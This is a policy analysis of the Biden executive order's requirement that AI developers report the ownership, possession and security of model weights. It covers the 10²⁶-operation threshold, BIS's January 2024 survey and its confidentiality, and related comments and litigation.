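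By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ operations. It gave figures for 25 of them, and only two exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold: Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. The Opus figure is speculative, and Epoch AI's range for it, 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, extends below the threshold. The eight models without figures included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so more than two models could already have exceeded 10²⁶.

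Newer counts add little. Sexton (2026) wrote in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a May memo for the think tank Third Way, that only a handful of models were believed to have passed 10²⁶, but he took this from Epoch AI's 2025 pages. In July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Larger runs may not be public. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI notes in its yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models.

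Outside estimates of the number of operations used to train a model are rough. Epoch AI considers the figures labeled "speculative" in its main database accurate only to within a factor of 30 in either direction. Its estimates based on a model's test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average in the cases it could check. One advantage of making companies report was that a developer could have given BIS the actual number from its own records.

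In 2025, Epoch AI projected that if trends continued, about 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, but it used mainly the same Epoch AI dataset, so the two forecasts are not independent. Both count models worldwide, whereas BIS would have dealt with American companies, several of which release more than one model a year. BIS expected the number of companies covered to rise, but noted that the Secretary could limit the increase by updating the thresholds.

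### Whether 10²⁶ picked out the weights worth stealing

Biden's order used the number of training operations as a proxy for danger, but the weights item also needed it to indicate how valuable a stolen copy would be. Heim (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, makes the best case for using training compute: it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Heim still calls it an imperfect proxy, and would use it to decide which models deserve notification and closer testing, then use the test results to inform the choice of safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "very imperfect" because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk, but praises the order for using compute mainly as a trigger for scrutiny.

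Theft gives the measure some extra support, since the training cost that a thief avoids rises with the number of operations.

The reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations was aimed at the next generation of models, so it was too high to cover those that thieves might have wanted when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, about a fifth of the threshold, and 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra.

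BIS's draft rule might still have required reporting on some smaller models. A training run above 10²⁶ operations would have triggered a company's first notification, but the questions that followed were to cover the weights of "any dual-use foundation models", which BIS defined by capability without a compute threshold. A company that crossed the threshold once could therefore also have faced questions about its older models. However, BIS says in its introduction to the rule that reporting was intended for models that met the technical conditions, which suggests a narrower scope.

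#### Smaller models

The number of training operations needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithms become between 1.8 and 5.3 times more efficient each year. At those rates, a model comparable to one trained with 10²⁶ operations would take between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, well below the reporting threshold even at the slower rate.

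Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, mainly because it put more effort into post-training, the training that follows the initial run on large amounts of text. Epoch AI's rough mid-2025 estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If that is about right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, would not have triggered a report. This is far from certain, because an error of less than a factor of two could put GPT-4.5 above the threshold.

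Extra computing when a model is in use can also make up for less computing in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Relying on extra computing during use also makes theft somewhat less attractive, because the thief has to pay for it every time the model is used.

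The AI Index reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to better selection and cleaning of the training data. Similar benchmark scores do not make the two models equally useful for a cyberattack. However, the smaller model would be far easier for a thief to carry off, because at two bytes per parameter it takes up 64 gigabytes, while Grok 4 would take up several terabytes.

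A high operation count can also overstate a model's capability. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining (the initial training run) than any earlier model but was not judged markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Expensive weights also lose value quickly. Epoch AI found that openly available models small enough for a personal computer tend to match the frontier in less than a year. A fixed threshold would therefore gradually fill the reports with models whose theft mattered little, because equally capable ones could be downloaded.

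#### Distilled and fine-tuned copies

In distillation, a developer transfers much of a large model's ability to a smaller one by training the small model on the large model's answers. Training the small model can take a tiny fraction of the operations used to train the large one. BIS defined training as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power", which seems to exclude the computation used to produce those answers. A distilled copy of a reportable model could therefore have fallen below the threshold, although a thief who took its weights would get much of the same ability in a smaller file. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, small versions of its reasoning models, probably took less than 10²⁵ operations each.

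Fine-tuning can take a model's total training compute over the reporting threshold even when no single run exceeds it. For example, an initial run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later training of 2 × 10²⁵ add up to 1.1 × 10²⁶. Biden's order covered "any model that was trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests adding the parts together. BIS included fine-tuning in its definition of a training run but applied the threshold to "any AI model training run", which leaves it unclear whether later rounds count toward the first run's total. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

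A company that fine-tuned a model someone else had trained with 10²⁶ operations would probably not have triggered BIS reporting, since its own training run would be small. Its weights would still be as valuable to a thief as the original's, and perhaps stored on less secure servers. Epoch AI does not count such variants separately, which makes sense for measuring how many large training runs there are, but each copy of the weights also needs to be secured.

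Some critics would replace the count of operations altogether. A JOLT Digest (2026) paper warns that more efficient designs may make definitions based on that count unsustainable, and lists test scores, revenue, user numbers and uses as other ways to classify models. Sexton wants a definition that officials can update, ideally based on capability. Biden's order already included a capability definition and an instruction to update the numbers, but a developer can test a model's capability only once the weights are on its servers.

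## What developers had to say about their weights

The item on weights in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is 25 words long. It covers the "ownership and possession" of the weights of "any dual-use foundation models" and any physical and cybersecurity measures a company had "taken to protect" them.

In September 2024 BIS copied this wording into its proposed rule without adding to it. The definitions in the Federal Register cover "knowledge", a word that appears nowhere else in the new section, but not "ownership" or "possession". Unless BIS explained those two terms in its questions, each company had to interpret them itself.

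### Owners and holders

Ownership is the legal right to decide who may use, copy or sell the weights. For a file of numbers, that right rests largely on contracts and secrecy. Possession means having the file, but for security purposes it matters only if the holder can run the file or make a working copy from it.

A company can own weights that it has never stored on its own machines, and it can hold copies of weights that belong to someone else. Officials therefore need to know who owns a model to find out who may lawfully sell it, and who holds copies to find out where it could be stolen.

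Even a developer with no partners has many copies of its weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) distinguishes between pre-trained weights, weights from intermediate checkpoints and the weights of fine-tuned models. A checkpoint is a copy that the developer saves partway through training, for instance to resume after a crash. One from late in the run may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. The executive order's definition of a model weight doesn't distinguish between these files, so on a plain reading companies had to account for all of them.

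The copies are not always in the data center either. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways to steal weights. A developer that reported only its official, well-guarded copy would have left out any less secure copies, which would be easier to steal.

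Possession is harder to determine for a cloud host. Companies training advanced models often do not own or directly control the chips, as Chaudhry (2024) pointed out in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment on the proposed rule from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. A developer's weights can therefore be created on another company's machines. If the developer encrypts the file and keeps the key, the host cannot use the weights it stores. But to run the model, the chips need the weights in readable form, usually in memory on machines that the host maintains. Some chips can shield data in memory from the host's own administrators. Whether the host "possesses" the weights then depends on who controls the key, how the chips are set up, and who can change either.

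A commercial partner may have a license to run the model for its own customers. The partner then has a working copy that it does not own, and the developer has to rely on the partner's security and on the contract.

A company might own the weights while its subsidiary runs the servers, perhaps in another country. BIS wrote that its rule would apply to American entities "including foreign branches", but a foreign subsidiary is usually a separate legal entity, not a branch. A developer that answered strictly for itself could have treated the subsidiary as an outside party or left it out.

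Access to the weights varies most among contractors. Some test a model by sending it questions through an interface and have no copy of the weights, while others receive the weight file to fine-tune the model. A report that said only "contractors have access" would not distinguish these cases. A developer can often give a contractor what it needs through an interface designed to resist copying.

Because Biden used the word "any", the weights item was not limited to a company's own models. A cloud company that also trained large models had to report as a developer, and read literally, the item would have required it to report on the weights it stored for customers too. Biden may not have intended this, since the customers would normally report the same weights themselves, but a second report would have been useful because officials could have compared the two.

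### What counts as a protective measure

Physical measures, such as guards, locked cages and hardware that reveals tampering, keep people and devices away from the machines. Cybersecurity measures restrict what someone can do over a network or with a login. They include encryption, strong authentication, prompt software updates and monitoring for unusual traffic.

Physical security and cybersecurity overlap. RAND describes a USB cable, on sale for $180, that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Someone has to get into the building to plug it in, and a cybersecurity team then has to notice what it does. A company that described its locks and its network defenses separately might not have described how the two connect.

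RAND compiled 38 attack methods that could help someone steal weights and sorted them into nine categories. Fifteen are more or less ordinary digital intrusion, such as exploiting software flaws or using stolen credentials. Seven involve unauthorized physical access, including extreme cases such as an armed break-in and a military takeover.

Five more depend on recruiting or pressuring people. An attacker could bribe an employee, extort one, get an accomplice hired, pressure the organization, or use access the organization had approved. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Yet neither "physical" nor "cybersecurity" plainly covers background checks or limits on what one person can do alone. Many companies would probably have included some of this under cybersecurity, but one that left it out could have argued that it hadn't been asked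 to report it.

An attacker without access to the weight file can still distill an imitation from a hosted model's answers, or try to work out the weights from its outputs. RAND lists both methods, and most of its experts agreed that their feasibility was highly uncertain. A developer can defend against them by limiting how many questions a customer may send and by watching for suspicious patterns. Such limits may not count as measures "taken to protect those model weights", because they protect what the model can do, and the weights never leave the server.

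Developers had to report "ongoing or planned" training, but the only protective measures they had to report for weights were those already "taken". A developer about to move its weights to a better-guarded data center did not have to report the move, and it could not count the new protections until they were in place. A company that only intended to develop a model had no weights yet, so it would have had plans to report but nothing under the weights item.

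### Copying and tampering

Developers also had to report how they protected the integrity of training. This requirement addresses different attacks from the weights requirement, but the two are easy to confuse because many of the same guards and passwords serve both.

A thief needs to read the weights and get them out of the building or off the network, whereas a saboteur needs to alter the training data, the code or a checkpoint.

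Some protections work against theft or tampering but not both. A developer can check a file against a digital fingerprint computed earlier, which shows whether anyone has altered the file but not whether anyone has copied it. Limits on outgoing traffic can slow the copying of several terabytes, but they don't prevent data poisoning, since an attacker may have planted the poisoned data on public websites long before the developer collected it. RAND left data poisoning out of its list of attacks because it is unlikely to be part of a theft.

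The division is imperfect because an intruder who edits finished weights does not interfere with the training process. This kind of tampering fits better under the measures that protect the weights. "Protect" is broad enough to include it, and a careful developer would have reported on both risks.

Biden mentioned "sophisticated threats" only in connection with training. For weights, he did not specify which attackers the measures should stop, although a foreign intelligence service and an amateur hacker call for very different defenses.

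### Holders with no duty to report

The duty to report on weights applied only to companies that were developing such models or intended to. It did not cover a cloud provider that trained no models of its own, a business that had licensed a copy, or a contractor with a copy on its servers, however capable the model was. It also did not cover someone who bought the weights from a bankrupt developer and never trained anything.

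Biden's order required companies to report on model weights if they were developing a model, whereas its rule for computing clusters was based on possession and also covered individuals. BIS proposed extending the weight-reporting duty to individuals, but a large training run or a new cluster would still trigger the report.

*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), a BIS press release, described the proposed rule as mandatory reporting for leading AI developers and cloud providers. The rule would have required cloud providers, as such, to report their clusters, though the description could give the impression that they would also have to account for the models they hosted. BIS could put questions about weights to anyone who filed a notification, but the rule gave it no way to find a host whose clusters were too small to report.

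There are reasons for not requiring holders to report. A developer usually knows who has lawful copies of its model, so its one report can cover many holders and save officials from sorting through duplicates. A rule based on possession would also have been difficult to apply to a cloud provider that stores encrypted files and does not know what is in them. But a developer's knowledge of its partners' security depends on what they choose to tell it.

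BIS could still have sent a holder one of its ordinary surveys, but it first had to know that the holder existed.

Two of the comments on the proposed rule suggested ways to close part of the gap. Chaudhry wanted developers to report which hardware they had used, which would have shown BIS where the weights were created. He also wanted a confidential channel through which workers at AI companies could report national security risks, in case a company's own report was misleading or incomplete. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* for a voluntary reporting channel open to individual staff and third parties. An engineer who knew about a forgotten copy of the weights on a workstation could have reported it through either channel.

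### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its weights can still own them and restrict their use with a license, but anyone who has downloaded the file possesses it. The weights item has no exception for published models. A truthful report on one might have said that the developer owned the weights, did not know how many people had copies, and took no measures to keep those copies secure.

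A developer that publishes some of its models may still have secret weights to report on, even though guarding copies of a published model does nothing to keep it secret. NTIA notes that a developer can publish a base model and then build a closed product from it, so the fine-tuned version may need as much protection as any other closed model. Weights intended for publication also need guarding until release, especially if the developer first shares them with a small group of researchers to look for problems. After release, users need some assurance that nobody has tampered with the file on the official download page.

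The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that ownership and possession are a poor fit for open-source projects. It argued that contributors may work informally and across borders, so it is often unclear who owns or holds the model, and that a reporting duty could discourage people from taking part. This is a fair description of much open-source software, but it is less convincing for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Whoever rented or bought the tens of thousands of chips is easy to identify, and a contributor who fine-tuned the result on a small budget would have stayed well below the threshold. The objection would have been stronger if BIS had lowered the threshold or if informal groups had learned to train very large models together.

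On 26 February 2024, NTIA opened the separate consultation on published weights that Biden had ordered in section 4.6, with a list of questions in the Federal Register (2024). It asked, for example, whether weights become "widely available" when 10,000 organizations or people have them, or a million, and whether anyone can regain control of weights that have already spread. It received 332 comments. In its July report, it concluded that the evidence did not definitively show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. A fact sheet from NTIA (2024) summarized the advice as monitoring the risks while leaving currently available open models unrestricted.

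The report mentions that the French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which lets users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. No central host could take the file down, so a government that wanted the copies back would have had nobody to approach.

### Nothing to measure the answers against

NTIA asked the public, among other things, which storage practices, if any, were "necessary to prevent unintentional distribution of model weights". A month earlier, BIS had sent companies a mandatory survey under the same executive order. The Commerce Department was therefore collecting descriptions of weight security through one agency while asking the public, through another, what good weight security was.

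Biden pointed to guidance that NIST was to write for red-team tests, but he named no guidance, existing or planned, for weights. He did not connect the weights item to the secure-development guidelines he had also ordered from NIST. In section 4.3, he told officials to take steps toward making security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, but he gave no similar instruction for AI developers.

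#### RAND's five levels

The closest thing to a standard at the time was RAND's five-level scale, which came out after BIS had sent the January survey. RAND had experts score how likely each of five kinds of attacker, from amateurs to the most highly resourced state operations, was to succeed with each of the 38 methods, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). For each method, RAND found the weakest kind of attacker that scored above 1 and assigned the relevant defenses to the matching security level. A developer at level 3 should be able to withstand the third kind of attacker, a mixed group that includes skilled hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees.

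The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the scale's upper levels are less certain. RAND's scores are rough averages of opinion, and it warned that the public record understates what states can do because most of their operations never come to light. Even so, BIS could have used such a scale in its proposed rule to ask each company which kind of attacker it believed it could stop and why, and the answers could have been compared. Instead, BIS repeated the order's wording.

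Later work has built on RAND's levels for weights rather than replacing them. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the scheme to the know-how behind AI progress. They identified 44 methods of attack and proposed a parallel set of five levels.

#### Breaches and inspections

Developers had no duty under section 4.2 to tell the government when someone stole their weights, even if the theft came a week after they had reported on their defenses. BIS could have asked about thefts under its proposed topic of other "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", but only in the questions that followed a notification. Chaudhry suggested a one-week deadline for reporting unexpected behavior, by which he meant dangerous new abilities in a model, not security breaches.

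A notification rule would have missed any theft that the company had not noticed, and RAND reports that most advanced intrusions persist for years before anyone discovers them. The rule would still have helped with the thefts that companies did notice, and officials could have used the companies' reports to warn other developers about the same attacker.

Officials also had no plan to check the answers on site. Section 705 allows inspections, and BIS quoted that power in the introduction to its proposed rule. But the rule itself relied on written questions, with deadlines for correcting incomplete replies, so a company could have sent a complete reply that was wrong.

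Chaudhry suggested checking with a registry of advanced chips, eventually backed by mechanisms in the chips that could confirm their location. He reasoned that chips are physical objects and hard to copy. Weights are files and easy to copy, so a similar registry would not work for them. An inspector who found the authorized copy in its proper place still would not know whether another copy existed elsewhere.

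The order offered one partial remedy by telling Commerce to require "information, reports, or records". Records include documents that a company makes for its own purposes, such as access logs and hosting contracts. These are better evidence than a description written for the government, because a company that gave a false answer would also have to falsify its records to match.

### A hypothetical answer from a developer with two clouds

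This example is invented, including the companies, figures and contract terms. Larkfield has trained a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, which take up 3 terabytes at two bytes each. It rents its training cluster from Cloud A and offers the model to the public from there. It has also licensed the model to Cloud B, which sells access to its own business customers. Larkfield reports that it owns the weights outright and that Cloud B has only a license, then lists the copies.

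| Copy | Location | Who controls the key | Protection reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights and checkpoints | Cloud A, in storage | Larkfield | Encryption; 12 named employees can read the files |
| Copy serving Larkfield's customers | Cloud A, in chip memory | Larkfield | Outgoing traffic limited to 10 megabits per second |
| Copy serving Cloud B's customers | Cloud B | Cloud B | "Industry-standard security", required by contract |

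Larkfield claims sole title, so nobody else should be able to sell the model lawfully. Cloud B can open the weights without Larkfield's help, so for practical purposes it possesses them. Cloud A stores the file but doesn't have the key. Whether it can read the weights while the model is running depends on how well the chips shield their memory, which Larkfield has not explained. An official reading this would know to ask about Cloud B next.

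At the traffic limit of 10 million bits per second, a thief would need about 28 days to send out the whole three-terabyte file (24 trillion bits) by that route. This gives Larkfield some time to notice, if someone is monitoring the traffic. The thief could shorten the transfer to about seven days by first storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

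The reply about Cloud B is almost useless by comparison. "Industry-standard" refers to no particular standard, and Larkfield is only repeating a promise in a contract. But Cloud B may account for most of the risk. Suppose the chance of a theft within a year is 2 percent at Cloud A and 6 percent at Cloud B, and the two are independent. The chance of a theft from at least one of them is 1 − (0.98 × 0.94), or about 8 percent. An official who judged Larkfield by its detailed answers on Cloud A would have counted only 2 percent, about a quarter of the total.

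The official could not conclude that the list was complete, because Larkfield might in good faith have omitted a checkpoint that a researcher had left on a workstation. The official also could not tell whether the 12 employees were the only people who could read the files in practice, whether anybody had already copied the weights, or whether the measures would stop a foreign intelligence service. Logs from Cloud A might help with the second question and perhaps the third. For Cloud B, the official would need Cloud B's own records. If Cloud B trained no large models itself, it had no duty under section 4.2 to report on Larkfield's weights, and BIS would have had to send it a separate survey.

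## The January 2024 survey and what is known of its answers

BIS sent out its questionnaire on Friday 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. The same day, Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo said at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that her department was using the Defense Production Act to survey AI companies. She said they would have to tell the government every time they trained a new large language model and hand over the safety results for review. Her description went further than the order, which did not require a report for an ordinary language model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Raimondo did not explain what officials would do with the answers.

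Early accounts left out the weights item. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's summary dated the same day, lists computing power, safety testing and "the ownership of data being fed to the model" as things companies would have to report. It does not mention reporting on weights. Section 4.2 did not require developers to report who owned their training data, and their reporting duties mention ownership only in connection with weights, so somebody had probably misread the weights item.

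The following Monday, the White House AI Council was due to review progress on the order. Boak reported that day that the administration "will start implementing" the requirement, which he called chief among the order's 90-day goals. He did not mention the survey, which BIS had sent three days earlier. Ben Buchanan told him the administration wanted to make sure that regulators "are prepared to manage this technology". A questionnaire can help regulators prepare, but it could not enforce the safety bar that Buchanan described in the same interview.

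### How a survey becomes compulsory

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency cannot penalize anyone for ignoring a questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). To get a number for a new questionnaire, an agency normally has to invite public comment for 60 days and then for another 30. The two comment periods alone would have used up the 90 days that Biden had given Commerce.

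BIS runs its industry surveys under one standing clearance, OMB 0694-0119, and said in the Federal Register that it would use the same clearance for the quarterly reports. It very likely used that clearance for the January 2024 survey too.

This was quick, but it probably meant that nobody outside government had a formal chance to comment on the questions. It also stretched the clearance. BIS said its usual surveys cover subjects such as employment, supply chains, finances, production and export controls, and that some include "a few non-standard questions" for the industry concerned. Questions about who holds a model's weights, or whether a model can replicate itself, are far from those subjects. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) urged BIS to develop its standard questionnaire for the new rule through open consultation.

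Another agency or a senior official usually asks BIS for a survey, but the President requested this one. The later steps are the same, including a possible subpoena for a company that doesn't answer.

The last step of such a survey is usually a report. Eight days before the AI survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced another survey, on American companies' use of older types of computer chip. In that announcement, *BIS Deploys Assessment On The Use Of Mature-node Chip* (2024), the agency said it had conducted more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986, on subjects including shipbuilding and rocket propulsion, and pointed readers to public versions on its website.

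### The unnamed recipients

BIS wrote in September 2024 that it had surveyed "companies identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". It did not name them, say how many there were or explain how it had identified them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* refers to "major AI developers and compute providers", also without names. Press coverage in January mentioned OpenAI, Google and Amazon as companies the requirement would affect. They are reasonable guesses at who was surveyed, but no company appears to have confirmed publicly that it received the form.

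BIS and Wilson Sonsini described the recipients slightly differently. BIS mentioned only companies that were developing models or planning to, while Wilson Sonsini also included providers of computing power. Both may be right, because the largest cloud companies also develop models. But BIS said the survey collected information for all of section 4.2(a), which includes the separate duty to report large computing clusters. If BIS surveyed only developers, it would have missed any company that owned a reportable cluster but trained no models of its own.

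BIS could only survey companies it knew about, so it was more likely to miss a company quietly planning its first large training run than the best-known American developers, which publicize their models. BIS's September estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds is not a count of survey recipients. BIS described the recipients by the kind of model they were developing, without mentioning computing power, so some of them may have been well under 10²⁶ operations.

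At least some companies answered. BIS proposed requiring companies that had "already submitted complete information via the survey" to report only changes, and Wilson Sonsini wrote that Commerce had collected initial responses. Neither gave a response rate or mentioned a refusal.

### Clues to the questions

BIS did not publish the January questionnaire with its proposed rule. The confidentiality rule in section 705 protects what companies submit, not the blank form, and BIS told readers they could look up earlier surveys under its standing clearance in an OMB database. Still, no copy of the AI questionnaire seems to have figured in the public debate.

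The best evidence of the January 2024 survey's contents is a letter of 11 October 2024 from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 member companies. SIIA (2024) commented on the proposed quarterly reports, but it repeatedly referred to "the survey" as already having particular contents and asked BIS to change them.

| SIIA's request | What BIS had probably asked |
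|---|---|
| Update the benchmarks "collected to assess general performance" | Scores on particular standard tests |
| Make sure that questions on model evaluations cover the right unwanted behaviors | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Focus less on a "pause" in development or deployment | Whether, or when, the company would stop work on a model |
| Reflect the role that outside evaluators actually play | Whether outsiders had judged a model suitable for release |
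| Allow more open-ended answers | Some questions with a fixed choice of answers |

The right-hand column is an inference, because SIIA did not quote the form or claim to have received it. Some of SIIA's remarks may concern questions it expected BIS to ask under the new rule. But its complaint about a "pause" is too specific to have come from the executive order, which does not mention pausing.

Neither SIIA, in its letter, nor CCIA, in its comments, complained about questions on weights. The companies may have found those questions uncontroversial, or BIS may have repeated the order's wording, as it did in the proposed rule. Nobody has published the wording of the questions, but BIS wrote that the survey gathered information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)", so it almost certainly asked about the ownership, possession and protection of weights in some form.

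The form of the question would have affected how useful the answers were. If BIS asked a fixed-choice question, such as whether the company encrypted its stored weights, a developer with a well-guarded key and a developer whose whole staff could read the key might both have answered yes. If it asked an open question, it may have received several pages from one company and a sentence about industry standards from another. SIIA wanted more open answers because safety practices were still changing. That is a fair reason, but open answers would have made it harder to compare how well companies secured their weights.

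It is also possible that companies had nothing to declare. Few if any models in use had passed the 10²⁶ threshold, even by September 2024. If BIS asked only about the weights of models over the threshold, a leading developer could truthfully have replied that it had none yet and described its training plans instead. SIIA's remark about benchmarks is some evidence against this, because a company can report test scores only for a model that exists. But BIS might have written the questions with future models in mind.

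SIIA noted that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had agreed on principles for calculating training compute "since BIS issued its initial survey", so companies were probably counting in different ways in January. The treatment of multiply-accumulates alone could double a total, and BIS may therefore have received computing power figures that it could not safely compare.

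### What BIS reported, and what the press added

BIS does not appear to have published any findings from the survey, on model weights or anything else. Its two main public accounts of the survey date from September 2024. In the Federal Register, BIS gave the survey's date, said it was mandatory and described the recipients in general terms. In its press release, BIS called it "a pilot survey conducted by BIS earlier this year" and did not mention any results.

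At least one news report, by the government technology site MeriTalk, said that the pilot survey had "found" the proposed reports to be "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards". The second phrase comes from the BIS press release, where it directly follows the sentence about the pilot survey but refers to the reports that BIS proposed to collect in future. MeriTalk combined the two sentences and so presented the agency's argument for its own rule as a survey finding.

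In the same release, Alan Estevez, the Under Secretary who headed BIS, said that the proposed reports "would help us understand the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems". He did not say how much the January answers had already helped. Companies had to answer the survey, and Raimondo had presented it in January as the means of enforcing the order, though the word "pilot" might suggest that BIS regarded it mainly as a trial of its questions.

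BIS's argument for the rule reveals just as little about the survey's answers. It wrote that the government "needs" information about the cybersecurity measures protecting these models, eight months after requesting that information in the survey. This may only reflect the need for new reports in a fast-moving field. To show that few models exceeded the threshold, BIS cited a public review by Epoch AI, although its survey respondents had this information firsthand. It may have avoided relying on the survey because even a rough summary could have revealed something about a particular company.

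The public learned about weight security in 2024 from sources other than the survey, mainly RAND's interviews with experts. RAND could describe the weaknesses that worried those experts, but it could not compel companies to describe their own defenses. BIS used its legal power to require those descriptions, but the government has not made the answers public.

### Why confidentiality produced this result

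The public can't read an individual company's answer because of the confidentiality rule in section 705. BIS told respondents to the chip survey that their data were protected from requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public ask for federal records. SIIA and CCIA wanted the same protection stated explicitly for AI reports.

BIS expected to publish the key findings of its chip survey, which it ran in the same month under the same section of the law, so the rule alone does not explain why there is no summary of the AI survey. A likely reason for the difference is the number of companies. The chip survey covered users of chips in several industries, including telecommunications, cars, medical devices and defense, so totals would hide any one respondent's answers. The AI survey may have gone to a handful of companies that everybody in the industry could name.

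Even a summary of answers about weight security can do some of the damage that the confidentiality rule is meant to prevent. For example, if four developers replied and BIS reported that three of them kept an inventory of every copy of their weights, a foreign intelligence service would learn that one of four likely targets had lost track of some copies. Each of the three companies with full inventories could narrow it down to one of its three rivals.

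BIS could have released the blank form, the number of recipients and the share that replied without exposing anyone's defenses. It could also have said whether the answers led officials to do anything. Without such details, outsiders cannot judge whether BIS asked useful questions about weights, let alone whether the replies were reassuring.

Section 705 does not stop a company from publishing its own answers, because the duty of secrecy applies to officials. Companies have good reason not to publish them, since precise details of where the weights are stored and who can access them would help a thief.

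A collection of such accounts from several companies would itself be worth stealing. SIIA mentioned recent breaches of government-held information and considered email a poor way to send sensitive answers about AI models. It objected to "the practice of encrypting email attachments and separately emailing the attachment password", because anyone who broke into the inbox would have both. SIIA did not say that companies had returned the January survey this way, though the objection sounds like a complaint from experience. In September, after holding companies' answers for months, BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

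### The records lawsuit

On 14 November 2023 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the libertarian group that later opposed the proposed rule, filed a FOIA request with Commerce. It asked for records of the legal authority behind section 4.2, officials' emails on the subject and any unpublished final guidance on AI from the department. According to the foundation's *Complaint* (2024), Commerce should have responded by 28 December and had produced nothing. The foundation sued Commerce and NIST in the federal district court in Washington on 10 January 2024.

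By coincidence, the AFP Foundation announced its suit on 26 January 2024, the day BIS sent out the survey. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) gives the filing date as "today", but the court's stamp on the complaint shows an earlier date.

The foundation was suing to find out why Biden had used the DPA, not to get the companies' answers, which did not exist yet. Its request might still have turned up something about the survey, because it covered emails up to the day Commerce began its search. The five officials it named included Raimondo, her deputy and her chief of staff, but nobody from BIS. The request also covered anyone supervising the work on section 4.2, which would have included the BIS staff who ran the survey. Commerce replied that it could not search for such people without a name or job title. The foundation argued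 in its complaint that FOIA does not require either.

Even a complete victory in the lawsuit would probably have produced legal memos and emails but no survey answers. It is unclear what, if anything, Commerce released. In October 2024, when the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) announced its comment against the proposed rule, it mentioned no records from the lawsuit.

### The October 2024 memorandum

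On 24 October 2024 Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which the 2023 order had called for. The memorandum was a likely place for the survey's answers to shape policy publicly, since it covers foreign theft of AI technology and the testing of powerful models. However, its policy sections and instructions do not mention the survey or tell any agency to use its answers.

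Biden addressed weights under the term "critical technical artifacts," which he defined as information that would make it much cheaper for someone other than the developer to recreate, obtain or use a model's capabilities. The definition always covers weights and sometimes covers training data and code. He told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers, to consider whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to such artifacts. The January answers could have helped the committee examine a foreign investment in a cloud company, for example, because a developer's report on who possessed its weights might have shown that they were on the company's servers.

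Biden also gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain with Commerce and other departments, and to list the most plausible ways foreign actors could compromise them. Companies' descriptions of their defenses would be an obvious source for this list. It is unsettled whether section 705 would have let Commerce share those descriptions with other agencies. The deadline was 22 April 2025, three months after Trump revoked the 2023 order.

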